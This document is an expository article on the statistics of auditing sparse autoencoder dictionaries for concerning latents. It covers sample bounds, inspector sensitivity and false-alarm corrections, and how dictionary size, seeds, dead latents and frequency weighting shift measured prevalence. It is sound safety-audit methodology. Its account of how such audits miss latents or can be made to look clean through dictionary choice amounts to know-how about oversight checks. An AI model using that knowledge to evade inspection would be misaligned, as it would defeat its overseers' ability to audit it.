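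*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a recent version in detail. For each latent, the explaining model saw up to ten of the strongest examples and five from each quarter of the non-zero activations. The test used passages from different articles, with up to 50 on which the latent was active, 50 random ones on which it was inactive, and up to 50 harder ones on which it was inactive but another latent with a similar direction was active. A Qwen model and a Mistral model each wrote explanations and tested the other's. The harder passages matter to a safety audit because an explanation such as "text about weapons" may be good enough to distinguish a latent's passages from random text without showing whether the latent concerns hunting rifles or nerve gas.

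*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) defines several kinds of score. In detection, the second reader decides whether a whole passage activates the latent. In simulation, the reader predicts the activation strength at every token on a scale of 1 to 10, and the score is the correlation between these predictions and the real activations. In fuzzing, the reader judges particular tokens within passages already known to activate the latent. According to the same study, choices about the pipeline account for most of the variance in such scores, so scores from different laboratories' pipelines are hard to compare.

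The method includes examples from the whole range of activation to address a weakness in earlier work. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) noted in *Towards Monosemanticity* that many neurons seem to have one meaning in the passages that activate them most, but have several at lower activations. They divided the range between zero and each unit's maximum into 11 equal intervals and sampled evenly from them. An annotator, who did not know whether each unit was a latent or a neuron, scored each interval against the explanation suggested by the whole range. The scores covered confidence, specificity, and consistency with both the activating text and the words that the unit promotes.

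The work was slow, and the annotator scored only 412 intervals across 162 latents and neurons. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the annotator could not form a hypothesis about it. The median latent interval scored 12, and Bricken and colleagues considered any score above 8 quite interpretable. The explanations fitted strong activations better than weak ones. An auditor who reads only the top twenty examples would clear a latent that fires most strongly on innocent passages, even if it fires more weakly on concerning ones.

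That study had one annotator, who was also an author, so it could not measure agreement between annotators. *From Input to Output* (2026) had two researchers judge the same 40 latents independently. They agreed on 92.5% of the latents when judging whether an interpretation was plausible (kappa 0.826, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). They agreed on only 70% (kappa 0.576) when choosing one of three labels for the relation between what activates a latent and what it does to the output. An auditor with a narrow definition needs the second judgement, which is harder. Agreement would not prove accuracy, because two readers can overlook the same thing.

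### Machine explanations

Bricken and colleagues had already automated the process in 2023. Anthropic's Claude wrote an explanation of each latent and then used it to predict the latent's activation on 60 unseen passages of nine tokens. They correlated these 540 predictions per latent with the true activations. Claude also predicted from the explanation which words a latent would promote, and was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, against 50% for random guessing.

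The quality of the explanations depends heavily on which model writes them. Weng and colleagues compared three explaining models on latents from five layers of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, scoring each explanation by the correlation between simulated and real activations. They counted explanations that scored above 0.2 as interpretable to people. DeepSeek-R1 passed this threshold with 80% of its explanations, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 72% and QwQ-32B with 43%. Their average scores were 0.33, 0.29 and 0.19. On samples of computer code, QwQ-32B repeated meaningless phrases and produced garbled text. All three models are now old, and the spread between them matters more than the ranking. An auditor who changed only the explaining model could go from having usable descriptions of most latents to having them for fewer than half.

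A high average score does not establish that the latents describe anything the model has learned, and it is even weaker evidence that the inspection would recognise a dangerous latent. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, cites experiments in which dictionaries for models with random weights, which have learned nothing, got aggregate scores similar to those for trained models. Bricken and colleagues had also tried a random model, and found mostly latents for single words, along with others that they could not interpret. The survey treats every description as a hypothesis that needs testing, and points out that one description can fit several unrelated latents.

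A latent can also be unreliable even when its description is right. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had language models write new passages with the same meaning as a latent's activating examples, and found that many interpretable latents often failed to activate on them. Feature sensitivity, their term for how reliably a latent activates on such passages, fell on average as dictionaries grew. The audit's arithmetic instead requires labeller sensitivity, which is the probability that the inspection flags a concerning latent.

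### Correcting a clean sample for missed latents

Write s for labeller sensitivity and p for prevalence, and suppose for the moment that the inspector never flags a harmless latent. A random draw produces a flag only if the latent is concerning and the inspector notices, which has probability s × p. The probability that n draws produce no flags is therefore

(1 − sp)ⁿ

This is the earlier expression for a clean sample with sp in place of p. The zero-hit bound now limits sp, and dividing by s gives the limit on prevalence:

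p ≤ (1 − 0.05^(1/n)) / s ≈ 3/(ns)

If the auditor reads 1,000 latents, a sensitivity of 0.7 raises the limit from 0.30% to 0.43%, or from 36,000 to 51,000 of 12 million latents. A sensitivity of 0.2 would raise it to 1.5%. To get back to 0.30% at a sensitivity of 0.7, the auditor has to read about 1,430 latents.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove a version of this that also covers samples with hits. The auditor computes the usual upper limit from the number of flags and divides it by a lower bound on the inspector's sensitivity that holds for every concerning item. False alarms can only raise the number of flags, so they make the limit more cautious but still valid. To limit prevalence, the auditor could instead divide by the average sensitivity over all the concerning latents in the dictionary, but would then have to know that average, including the contribution of types of latent that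 nobody has thought of.

At a sensitivity of 0.7, reading new latents lowers the limit more than reading the same latents twice. If two readers' mistakes were independent, together they would catch 91% of concerning latents, and 1,000 latents read twice would give a limit of 0.33%. Reading 2,000 different latents once each would give 0.21%. Second readings are still worth having on part of the sample, because disagreements between readers show that at least one of them has made a mistake.

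### Correcting for false alarms

The cautious limit becomes useless if an inspector raises many false alarms. A machine that flags 3% of harmless latents will make any dictionary look at least 3% dangerous. The standard correction dates from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it from the two ways in which a flag can arise. Let c be the specificity, the probability that the inspector clears a harmless latent. The expected share of latents with a flag is then

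f = sp + (1 − c)(1 − p)

The first term is the correct flags and the second is the false ones. Solving for p gives the Rogan–Gladen estimate:

p = (f + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

Suppose a machine flags 30 latents in a sample of 1,000 and has a sensitivity of 0.7. If its specificity is 0.98, the estimated prevalence is 0.01/0.68, or about 1.5%. If the specificity is 0.99, the estimate nearly doubles to 2.9%. If it is 0.97, false alarms account for all 30 flags and the estimate is zero. An error of one percentage point in the specificity therefore changes the estimate more than any likely error in the sensitivity.

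Real calibrations are seldom that precise. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to a model used to classify pairs of points from peer reviews as similar or dissimilar. The model had correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, so it falsely flagged about 3.2% of dissimilar pairs as similar. The researchers set the estimate to zero whenever the share of pairs flagged fell below that rate. This was reasonable for their purpose, but dangerous latents may well be rarer than 3%. If one latent in a thousand were concerning, only about one in 38 flags from an inspector with these error rates would be correct, and an estimate of zero would be no evidence that the dictionary was clean.

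The denominator, s + c − 1, is also close to zero for an inspector who does little better than chance. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the correction then becomes unstable and its intervals can widen sharply. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a different failure, in which an automated judge caught only about a fifth of the defects in AI agents' work. The judge flagged nothing in one set of conversations, and no reweighting of zero flags can recover the true rate. The auditor can still set an upper limit in this case, provided they have a trustworthy floor for the sensitivity. With a floor of 0.2, zero flags among 1,000 latents would mean a prevalence of at most 1.5%.

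For a sample of a thousand, the simplest remedy is to have people re-examine every flag. Checking thirty latents at ten minutes each takes five hours. If the people reliably recognise false alarms, the specificity of the whole process is close to 1, and only the sensitivity remains a concern. Wrongly dismissing concerning latents lowers the sensitivity, so the auditor should measure it for the whole process and not for the machine alone.

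### Measuring sensitivity

To measure sensitivity, the auditor needs to run the inspection on latents known to be concerning and count how many it flags. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating both error rates of a machine judge from a calibration set, which is a set of items with trusted labels. Suppose the set contains 50 concerning latents and the inspection catches 35. The estimated sensitivity is 0.7, but a sensitivity as low as 0.55 is compatible with that result. If the auditor allows a 2.5% chance of error for the sensitivity and 2.5% for the sample, a sample of 1,000 latents with no flags gives an upper limit on prevalence of 0.66%, or 80,000 latents. Treating 0.7 as exact would give only 0.43%.

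*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) applied the correction to a measured difference between two conditions, which fell from 0.113 to 0.032. The study's main rater had found a difference of 0.070. With only 48 calibration items per condition, the corrected interval included zero. The study concludes that the correction is useful when there are enough calibration items and they represent the items under study.

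Representative data are hard to get for a dictionary. The ideal would be to examine random latents very thoroughly and use the concerning ones. But if one latent in a thousand is concerning, finding 50 would require about 50,000 thorough examinations, and anyone able to do that many would have little need for the less thorough inspection.

The alternative is to plant test cases. The auditor takes latents that targeted searches have already found, or latents from a model trained to misbehave, and mixes them into the reading list without telling the inspectors. This takes little effort and guards against inattention. It is also likely to overstate sensitivity, because somebody had to recognise the planted latents as concerning, so they will tend to have clear activating passages and obvious descriptions. The set is less likely to include latents that have a harmful meaning only at weak activations,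 or that affect the output in ways their activating text does not suggest.

Suppose half of the concerning latents are obvious and half are obscure, and inspection catches 90% of the obvious ones and 10% of the obscure ones. Its true sensitivity is 0.5. If all the planted cases are obvious, the auditor will measure a sensitivity of 0.9. After finding no concerning latents in a sample of 1,000, the auditor will then report an upper limit on prevalence of 0.33%, when the correct limit is 0.60%. Planting several kinds of latent and using the lowest sensitivity among them would help, but only with the kinds that the auditor knows how to find.

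### When a machine reads every latent and people check what it cleared

In a two-stage inspection, a language model labels all 12 million latents, in place of a targeted search. People then read the latents it flagged and a random sample of the rest, just as they would sample the latents a search left out.

Suppose the machine flags 60,000 latents and clears 11.94 million. One person could read the flagged ones in about half a year, at a minute each. People also check 3,000 random latents from the cleared group and find none concerning. We can then say with 95% confidence that at most 0.1% of the cleared group is concerning, so the machine missed at most about 11,900 latents. If people had found one concerning latent in the sample, that limit would have been about 18,900, and there would also have been good evidence that the machine had missed at least 200.

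Machine labelling hardly changes this limit. If people had read 3,000 random latents from the whole dictionary and found none concerning, the limit would have been about 12,000. Machine labelling lowers the limit only by the share of the dictionary that it flags, here 0.5%. But it does help people find concerning latents, because they can check the 60,000 flagged ones and confirm many that random reading would have missed.

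Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that the limit on missed items holds however good or bad the machine is. If people have read everything that the machine flagged and confirmed F concerning latents, and at most U remain among those it cleared, then the share caught is at least

F / (F + U)

With 3,000 confirmed latents and at most 11,900 missed, the auditor can guarantee only that the machine found at least 20% of the concerning latents. Guaranteeing 90% would take about 107,000 checks that turn up no missed latents. The guarantee is much stronger in the paper's example, a search through 100,000 sentences that returns 30,000. Reviewers check 500 of the returned sentences and find 100 relevant, then check 300 of the others and find none. This guarantees that the search found at least 85% of the relevant sentences. Relevant sentences are common in that collection, so missing a few hundred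 makes little difference to the share found.

As with the definition of "concerning", the auditor has to fix the machine's instructions and its threshold for flagging in advance, and draw a new sample if either changes later. An auditor who is unsure about the threshold can name several at the start, as with definitions. In the paper's example, three versions of a search return 15%, 30% and 38% of the collection, and 300 clean checks for each give limits on the missed items of 1.16%, 0.95% and 0.84% of the collection. An auditor with a target of 1% can then choose the 30% version and avoid reading the extra items the 38% version returns.

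The main theorems also assume that the people make no mistakes. If their sensitivity is 0.7, the limit of 11,900 becomes 17,000. But the correction should use their sensitivity to the latents that the machine missed, which are likely to be the difficult ones. Suppose again that half the concerning latents are obvious and half are obscure, and that the machine and the people each catch 90% of the obvious ones and 10% of the obscure ones. Of every 1,000 concerning latents, the machine clears 50 obvious and 450 obscure ones. The people would recognise 45 of each, or 90 of the 500. Their sensitivity is 0.5 in the dictionary as a whole but 0.18 in the cleared group, so the limit on missed latents becomes 66,000.

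People who check the cleared latents by reading the machine's descriptions would do even worse, because a misleading description would mislead them too. They need to see activating passages from the whole range, without the machine's classification, and preferably evidence the machine wasn't given, such as what the model writes when the latent is turned up. The planted cases for this stage should come from latents that the machine cleared by mistake.

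## How the choice of dictionary changes the fraction

Prevalence can differ between dictionaries trained on the same model. Weng and colleagues trained six dictionaries on layer 17 of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, each with 20,480 latents. By the same test, the number of safety-related latents ranged from 0 to 1,160 per dictionary (0% to 5.7%). An auditor who drew 1,000 latents at random from each dictionary would expect about 57 safety-related ones from the dictionary with the most and none from the dictionary with the fewest.

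### Six dictionaries for one layer

Five of the six dictionaries decompose the output of the layer's MLP, the block that processes each token separately. The sixth decomposes the residual stream just after that block. All six are TopK autoencoders, which set all but the k most active latents to zero at each token, so the researchers could choose the sparsity directly. The shares below are calculated from the published counts.

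| Site | Latents active per token (k) | Reconstruction error | Safety-related latents | Share of all latents | Share of live latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP output | 20 | 0.0346 | 366 | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| MLP output | 200 | 0.0191 | 1,160 | 5.7% | 5.8% |
| Residual stream | 200 | 0.0858 | 505 | 2.5% | 2.6% |
| MLP output | 500 | 0.0125 | 775 | 3.8% | 4.1% |
| MLP output | 1,000 | 0.0061 | 264 | 1.3% | 1.4% |
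| MLP output | 2,000 | 0.0004 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The dictionary with no safety-related latents is also the most accurate. A developer who wanted a clean audit could choose it and cite its accuracy as the reason.

Weng and colleagues attribute the rise and fall to the way sparsity distributes latents. Sensitive subjects such as terrorism take up a small part of the activation space and come up rarely. When very few latents are active at once, the latents cluster around a few main directions. When more are active, the latents represent the sensitive subjects in finer detail. When still more are active, the latents spread out, and each begins to contribute to several unrelated concepts.

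The filters that Weng and colleagues applied to 10,000 pairs of queries with and without the sensitive concept probably contribute too. The first filter required at least 75% of the queries that activated a latent to contain the concept. The second required the latent to activate on at least 20% of the queries that contained the concept. When k is 2,000, the average latent is active on nearly 10% of tokens. If that activity were spread evenly, the latent would be active somewhere in a 20-token query 87% of the time, with or without the concept, and would fail the first filter. When k is 20, the average latent would be active in only 2% of such queries, so many latents would fail the second. The model could therefore represent terrorism well even though the result was zero.

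The training text also matters. Weng and colleagues trained the dictionaries on queries and responses about politics, pornography, violence and terrorism, so 5.7% is probably higher than a dictionary trained on general text would give. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) offers a way to think about this, by treating training as a problem of allocating latents to features. Suppose feature i occurs with frequency pᵢ, and reconstructing it with nᵢ latents leaves an average error of Lᵢ(nᵢ). The autoencoder then chooses the numbers nᵢ to minimise

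p₁L₁(n₁) + p₂L₂(n₂) + …, subject to n₁ + n₂ + … = N

where N is the size of the dictionary. If every error fell as 1/nᵢ, the best nᵢ would be proportional to the square root of pᵢ. Making a rare subject four times as common in the training text would then roughly double its latents. The square root is only an illustration, and the paper concedes that real features break its assumption that each one occupies a separate, perpendicular part of the space.

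### Feature splitting

A larger dictionary often replaces one broad latent with several narrower ones. Bricken and colleagues called this feature splitting. In their one-layer model, a dictionary of 512 latents had one latent for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. A dictionary of 4,096 latents had three, which responded mainly to letters, to digits, and to strings that encode ordinary text. A dictionary of 16,384 latents had many more base64 latents.

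The San Francisco latent that Templeton and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet also split, becoming two latents and then eleven as the dictionary grew. If the number of latents for a concept grows by a factor of g and the number of live latents grows by a factor of G, the concept's prevalence changes by a factor of g/G. Between the smallest and largest dictionaries, g was 11 for San Francisco and G was 11.4, so its prevalence stayed close to one in a million. A concept with a single latent in both dictionaries would have become 11.4 times rarer.

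Now suppose that the smallest dictionary contained 1,000 concerning latents, each for a different concept.

| Live latents | Concerning latents if all split like San Francisco | Prevalence | Concerning latents if none split | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.03 million | 1,000 | 0.097% | 1,000 | 0.097% |
| 2.73 million | 2,000 | 0.073% | 1,000 | 0.037% |
| 11.7 million | 11,000 | 0.094% | 1,000 | 0.0085% |

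In the largest dictionary, an auditor would need to sample about 3,200 latents for a 95% chance of a hit if the concepts had split, and about 35,000 if they had not, even though the model would contain the same information about weapons in both cases.

Concerning concepts could also split faster than the rest. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes one way this can happen. If a model represents three colours and three shapes, a small dictionary might have six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape. A larger dictionary might have nine, one for each combination, because a single "blue square" latent describes a blue square more sparsely than separate "blue" and "square" latents. If blue were the concerning property, its prevalence would rise from one in six to three in nine. If only blue squares were concerning,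 the prevalence would rise from zero to one in nine.

The second case is more troubling for an audit. A small dictionary might have one latent for lying and another for the model's supervisors, and an auditor might judge both safe. A larger dictionary might have a latent for lying to supervisors, which the same auditor would flag.

Leask and colleagues tested how much of a larger dictionary is new by comparing the directions of latents in pairs of dictionaries for GPT-2. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In a dictionary of 1,536 latents, 657 had a similarity below 0.7 with every latent in a dictionary of 768. Adding such latents to the smaller dictionary tended to improve its reconstructions, so they carried information it had been missing. The other 879 latents mostly represented information that the smaller dictionary already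 captured.

They also trained a second autoencoder on the directions of a 49,152-latent dictionary to test whether those directions were themselves mixtures. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into components for science, fame and Germany, among others. Across the dictionary, such components accounted for 55% of the variance in the directions, so the decomposition is real but far from complete.

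Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a dictionary of unlimited size would return an ideal set of features, which smaller dictionaries summarize. If so, there would be one correct prevalence for an auditor to estimate. Leask and colleagues doubt that a dictionary of any size can give a complete list of indivisible features, and they recommend choosing the size to suit the task. They studied two small models and no dictionary close to 34 million latents, so the conjecture could still hold at a much larger scale. For now, an auditor has no true prevalence to check a result against.

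Changing the training penalty can change the count even if the dictionary stays the same size. Smith and colleagues tried a penalty that discourages latents from being active on more than about 10% of tokens. It removed these frequent latents, but the researchers warned that it might have split each one into several rarer latents that were just as hard to interpret.

### Dictionaries from different seeds

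Two dictionaries can differ even when their training differs only in the random seed, which determines the autoencoder's starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained such pairs and matched each latent in one dictionary with a unique partner in the other. Most current autoencoders learn two directions for each latent, one for detecting it and one for reconstructing the activation. Paulo and Belrose counted a latent as shared if both directions gave it the same partner, each with a similarity of at least 0.7. Two dictionaries of 32,768 latents for Pythia-160M shared only 42% of their latents, and two of about 131,000 for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. With nine seeds for the Pythia model, about 35% of the latents in a dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

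Other studies report better agreement. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 latents each on GPT-2. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, report an average correlation of 0.80 between matched latents from different runs of TopK autoencoders, and call for researchers to measure consistency routinely.

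Some of the disagreement between these figures comes from how similarity was measured. Gerasimov and colleagues compared only the reconstruction directions and let several latents share a partner, which is a more lenient test than Paulo and Belrose's. Their average correlation of 0.80 also does not mean that 80% of latents match. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) points out that whether two latents count as the same depends on what is compared (directions, activity, effects on the output or written explanations) and on the text used for the comparison.

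The type of autoencoder also matters. With the older ReLU design, which penalises activity instead of fixing the number of active latents, Gerasimov and colleagues found that 81% of latents were stable and only 0.3% unstable at a similar sparsity, though the reconstructions were less accurate. Longer training reduced the unstable share of the TopK dictionaries, but it levelled off at about 8% after ten billion tokens.

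Two dictionaries can share few latents and still contain the same fraction of concerning ones, just as two random samples of voters can have no one in common and still divide between the parties in the same way. Neither Paulo and Belrose nor Gerasimov and colleagues counted concerning latents, so their results don't show how much the fraction changes from seed to seed. In both studies, though, rare latents were less likely to reappear across seeds, which gives some reason for concern about them. In the GPT-2 dictionaries, unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones.

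An auditor could sample only latents that reappear across runs. This might lose little, since many unstable latents respond to word fragments, and removing them had only a small effect on the model's predictions. The unstable latents of different runs also spanned much the same region of activation space, which suggests that they represent the same structure with different directions. But a small average effect on ordinary text is weak grounds for ignoring a latent that might matter in a rare situation.

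The safer option is to keep every latent and audit several dictionaries. Suppose an auditor draws 1,000 latents from each of five dictionaries and finds none concerning. If the five prevalences are p₁ to p₅, the probability of this result is at most (1 − p̄)⁵⁰⁰⁰, where p̄ is their average. The average is therefore at most 0.06% with 95% confidence, although any one of the five could still have a prevalence of 0.3%. Applying this limit to a sixth dictionary would require further assumptions.

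### Which latents belong in the population

After choosing a dictionary, the auditor must decide which of its entries to sample from. Statisticians call the list of eligible entries the sampling frame. The main questions are whether to include dead latents, latents that activate too rarely to interpret, and duplicates.

About 65% of the latents in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary were dead. Suppose the dictionary had 12,000 concerning latents, all of them live. Prevalence would be 0.10% of the live latents but only 0.036% of the full list, so including the dead ones would make the dictionary look almost three times safer. Leaving them out avoids this dilution but assumes that a latent with no activity on the test sample can be ignored.

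A latent that counts as "dead" may still activate occasionally. Templeton and colleagues used a sample of 10⁷ tokens. If tokens were independent, the rule of three would give a latent that was inactive throughout this sample a 95% upper limit of 3 × 10⁻⁷ on its activation frequency, so it could still be active about 300 times in a billion tokens. This limit applies to one latent at a time. If a million latents had this frequency, about 50,000 of them would be inactive throughout the sample and count as dead.

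Tokens are not independent, which weakens the limit further. A latent for a particular subject tends to be active many times in one document and inactive in the next. In an extreme case, the latent is active on every token of a relevant passage. If the sample consisted of 10,000 passages of 1,000 tokens each, finding no activity would limit the share of relevant passages to 0.03%, which allows 300,000 activations in a billion tokens.

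Other definitions of "dead" are much looser. While training their dictionaries, Gerasimov and colleagues marked a latent as dead after more than 20 consecutive batches without activity, or about 164,000 tokens at 8,192 tokens a batch. A latent active on one token in a million has an 85% chance of being inactive for that long, but less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of being inactive on all of Templeton and colleagues' sample. The looser rule suits its purpose of giving idle latents extra training, but it would be a poor basis for excluding latents from an audit. An auditor can also test the supposedly dead latents on text about the harms in question and move any that become active onto the live list before drawing the sample.

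Live latents can fire too rarely to interpret. Smith and colleagues mention that in earlier work they sampled latents uniformly but left out those below a frequency cutoff, because they had too little data on them. This is reasonable for comparing the interpretability of autoencoders, but in a safety audit it may remove the latents that the auditor is looking for. Suppose a cutoff excludes 2 million of 12 million live latents, and a sample of 1,000 from the rest contains no concerning ones. At most about 30,000 of the remaining 10 million are concerning, but all of the excluded 2 million could be, so the limit for all live latents is about 17%.

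Searching more text is better than applying a cutoff. Collecting 20 examples of a latent that is active on one token in five million takes about 100 million tokens, which a computer can process without anyone reading them. If some sampled latents remain unreadable, it is more cautious to count them as concerning. If 40 latents in a sample of 1,000 were unreadable and none of the others were concerning, the upper limit on the fraction would be about 5.2%.

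Duplicates are harder to deal with. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, argue that when a dictionary has more latents than there are concepts to represent, the surplus must either die or duplicate other latents. *Understanding AI from the Inside* likewise lists duplication among the faults that poorly constrained training can produce. Merging duplicates can move prevalence in either direction. If a dictionary has 100,000 live latents and 100 are concerning, the prevalence is 0.10%. If 20,000 of the harmless latents are redundant copies, merging them into their originals raises prevalence to 0.125%. If instead the 100 concerning latents represent only 20 concepts, with five latents for each, merging those lowers prevalence to 0.02%.

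Merging also requires a threshold for calling two latents the same, and there is no standard one. Leask and colleagues used a similarity of 0.7 for GPT-2 but 0.4 for Google's Gemma 2, after exploring the data for each. It is simpler to leave duplicates in the frame and report how many distinct concepts the hits represent. An auditor who wants the share of distinct concepts has to group the latents first and then draw groups at random, because drawing individual latents would favour groups with more copies.

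### What an audit has to report

The statement "at most 0.3% of the model's features are unsafe" leaves out most of what a reader needs. For an imaginary audit, an adequate version might read as follows. The auditor used a TopK dictionary of 131,072 latents, with 64 active per token, trained from one seed on two billion tokens of web text and chat at the middle layer's residual stream. Of these latents, 120,000 were live, meaning they were active at least once on a separate sample of 100 million tokens from the same mixture. The auditor drew 1,000 of the live latents at random, without a frequency cutoff or any merging, and found none that met the attached definition of "concerning". Therefore, at most 0.3% of the live latents in this dictionary are concerning, assuming the inspection missed none.

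The report should also state when the auditor chose the dictionary. An auditor who tries six dictionaries and reports only the one with the lowest prevalence makes the same mistake as one who redraws a sample until it contains no unsafe features. The auditor can avoid this by choosing the dictionary before drawing the sample or by reporting the results for all six.

Suppose a company trains a new dictionary after safety training its model, and the estimated prevalence falls from 0.3% to 0.1%. The model may have changed, or the new autoencoder may have divided the same activations differently. To tell which, the company would have to train several dictionaries on each version of the model, changing only the random seed, and check whether prevalence differs more between versions than between seeds. Reusing the old dictionary would keep the list of latents fixed, but then prevalence could change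 only if latents became live or dead, or if the auditor's labels changed. Weighting latents by their activity would make the result depend less on how many latents each concept has.

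## Weighting the sample by how often a feature is active

Uniform sampling is as likely to select a latent that is active in every sentence as one that responds only to mentions of an obscure solvent. An auditor who wants to know what a model does in ordinary use may prefer to give more weight to latents that are active more often.

Let fᵢ be the activation frequency of latent i, which is the share of tokens in a stated body of text on which it is active. Let yᵢ be 1 if the latent is concerning and 0 if it is not. The frequency-weighted prevalence is

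Σ fᵢyᵢ / Σ fᵢ

The numerator is the average number of concerning latents active on a token, and the denominator is the average number of all latents active on a token. Suppose a dictionary has only three latents: one for punctuation that is active on 30% of tokens, one for cooking that is active on 9%, and a concerning one that is active on 1%. A third of the latents are concerning, but they account for only 0.01/0.40, or 2.5%, of the activity.

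### Drawing activations instead of latents

To bound this share, the auditor runs the text through the model and the autoencoder, picks activations uniformly at random, and inspects the latent each one belongs to. An activation here means one latent being active on one token, so a token with 300 active latents contributes 300 activations. The chance that a draw lands on a concerning latent is the weighted prevalence, so the zero-hit bound has the same form as before. After 1,000 draws with no concerning latent, the upper bound on concerning latents' share of the activity on that text is 0.3%.

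Picking a random token and then one of its active latents can bias the sample. If one token has 100 active latents and another has 400, each activation on the first token is four times as likely to be drawn. This bias does not arise with a TopK autoencoder that has the same number of latents active on every token. For other types, the auditor can measure every latent's frequency first and then draw latents with probability proportional to it. If the same latent comes up twice, both draws count towards n, but the auditor has to inspect it only once.

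Accountants have used this design, called dollar-unit sampling, for decades. *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing* traces it to Kenneth Stringer, who in the late 1950s began looking for a way to use sampling in his accounting firm's audits. The auditor draws individual dollars from a company's books and checks the invoice or account each one belongs to. If the sample contains no errors, the auditor can put an upper bound on the share of dollars in error. Items recorded at zero can't be drawn, so the auditor has to examine them separately. Features that were inactive on the text need separate treatment for the same reason.

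The accountants' version assumes that an item's error cannot exceed its recorded value. A ten-dollar invoice can be wrong by at most ten dollars, so it makes sense to check it less often than a million-dollar one. How often a latent is active doesn't limit its effect in this way, because a latent active on only one token in a billion could still matter a great deal on that token.

Weighting partly solves the problem of feature splitting. Suppose a latent for San Francisco is active on 22 tokens in a million, and a larger dictionary replaces it with eleven narrower latents, each active on two tokens in a million, with no overlap. The count rises from one to eleven, but the total activity stays the same. If several of the narrower latents are active on the same token, the total rises, so the correction is imperfect.

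The weighted share also depends on how many latents the dictionary activates per token. If concerning latents contribute 0.3 activations per token, they make up 0.6% of activations in a dictionary with 50 active latents per token and 0.1% in one with 300. An auditor comparing dictionaries should therefore report the number of activations per token from concerning latents as well as the share.

### Google DeepMind's two averages

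Smith and colleagues argued for frequency weighting in their 2025 post, though they were measuring interpretability rather than safety. Researchers normally take a plain average of the explanation scores of randomly chosen latents. Smith and colleagues argued that this average is wrong for someone who gives the model a typical prompt and looks at the active latents. That person will keep seeing the frequent latents, so an uninterpretable latent active on a tenth of all tokens should lower the score much more than a rare uninterpretable one.

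They illustrated this with a deliberately bad dictionary. Most of its latents each respond to one particular pair of words, which makes them easy to explain, and only the small remainder reconstruct the activations. Suppose 98,000 word-pair latents score 0.9 and the other 2,000 score 0. The plain average is 0.88, but if one word-pair latent and 1,000 of the others are active on a typical token, the weighted average is below 0.001.

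The same padding would mislead a safety audit. If 20 of the 2,000 working latents were concerning and each was active on half of all tokens, the uniform prevalence would be 0.02% and the weighted prevalence about 1%. Adding more word-pair latents would lower the uniform prevalence but barely change the weighted prevalence.

Smith and colleagues then compared the two averages on real dictionaries of about 131,000 latents, trained on layer 20 of Google's Gemma 2 9B chat model. They used four kinds of autoencoder, including one with the new penalty on very frequent latents, and varied the number of latents active per token. The uniform averages showed no clear pattern. The weighted averages fell as more latents became active per token, except that scores for the kind with the penalty began to rise again at the high end. The researchers had no good explanation for this rise.

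The averages differed because more frequent latents tended to have lower scores at every level of sparsity, although some frequent latents in the penalised dictionaries were interpretable. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* reports almost no clearly interpretable latents in its high-frequency band, which suggests that the tendency is not limited to language models.

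This is good evidence that the choice of weights can change which dictionary looks best, but weaker evidence that the frequent latents are faulty. Smith and colleagues were unsure whether anyone should try to remove these latents. A commenter on the post suggested that they might be the basis directions of subspaces that the model uses all the time. Such directions would look uninterpretable at a glance even if the dictionary had captured them correctly.

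### Latents that are active on much of the text

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether latents active on more than 10% of tokens are artifacts of the autoencoder. They removed the directions of these dense latents from the activations of a small Gemma model and trained a new autoencoder on what was left. It learned far fewer dense latents. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents, the new autoencoder learned dense latents again. Dense latents therefore seem to reflect signals that are present in the model's activations much of the time.

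Some of these signals have identifiable functions. Sun and colleagues found dense latents for a token's position in its sentence, paragraph or context, for whether a word is a content word, and for the first letter of the next token. Others affected how spread out the model's predictions were. But the researchers explained fewer than half of the dense latents they studied, and they suspect that some are noisy mixtures of rarer features.

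Dense latents often come in pairs with nearly opposite directions, and researchers disagree about why. Sun and colleagues think the autoencoder uses one latent for each end of a single line. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* had reported similar pairs in GPT-2, where the less frequent latent always seemed uninterpretable, and conjectured that this latent was a training failure that cancelled spurious activity in its partner.

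A few latents can use up a noticeable part of an auditor's sample. The densest latents in the GPT-2 dictionaries included two that tracked how late or early a token came in the context, active on about 40% and 35% of tokens. Another concerned the first token position (30%), and a fourth repetition (20%). Together, these four would contribute 1.25 activations per token, or about 4% of all draws in a dictionary with 32 latents active per token.

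Inspecting a dense latent once and reusing the label saves time, but a wrong label then affects many draws. The cautious rule of counting unreadable latents as concerning can also raise the bound considerably when those latents are dense. In a dictionary with 300 latents active per token, three unreadable latents, each active on 30% of tokens, account for 0.3% of the activity. That equals the upper limit obtained from 1,000 draws with no concerning latents.

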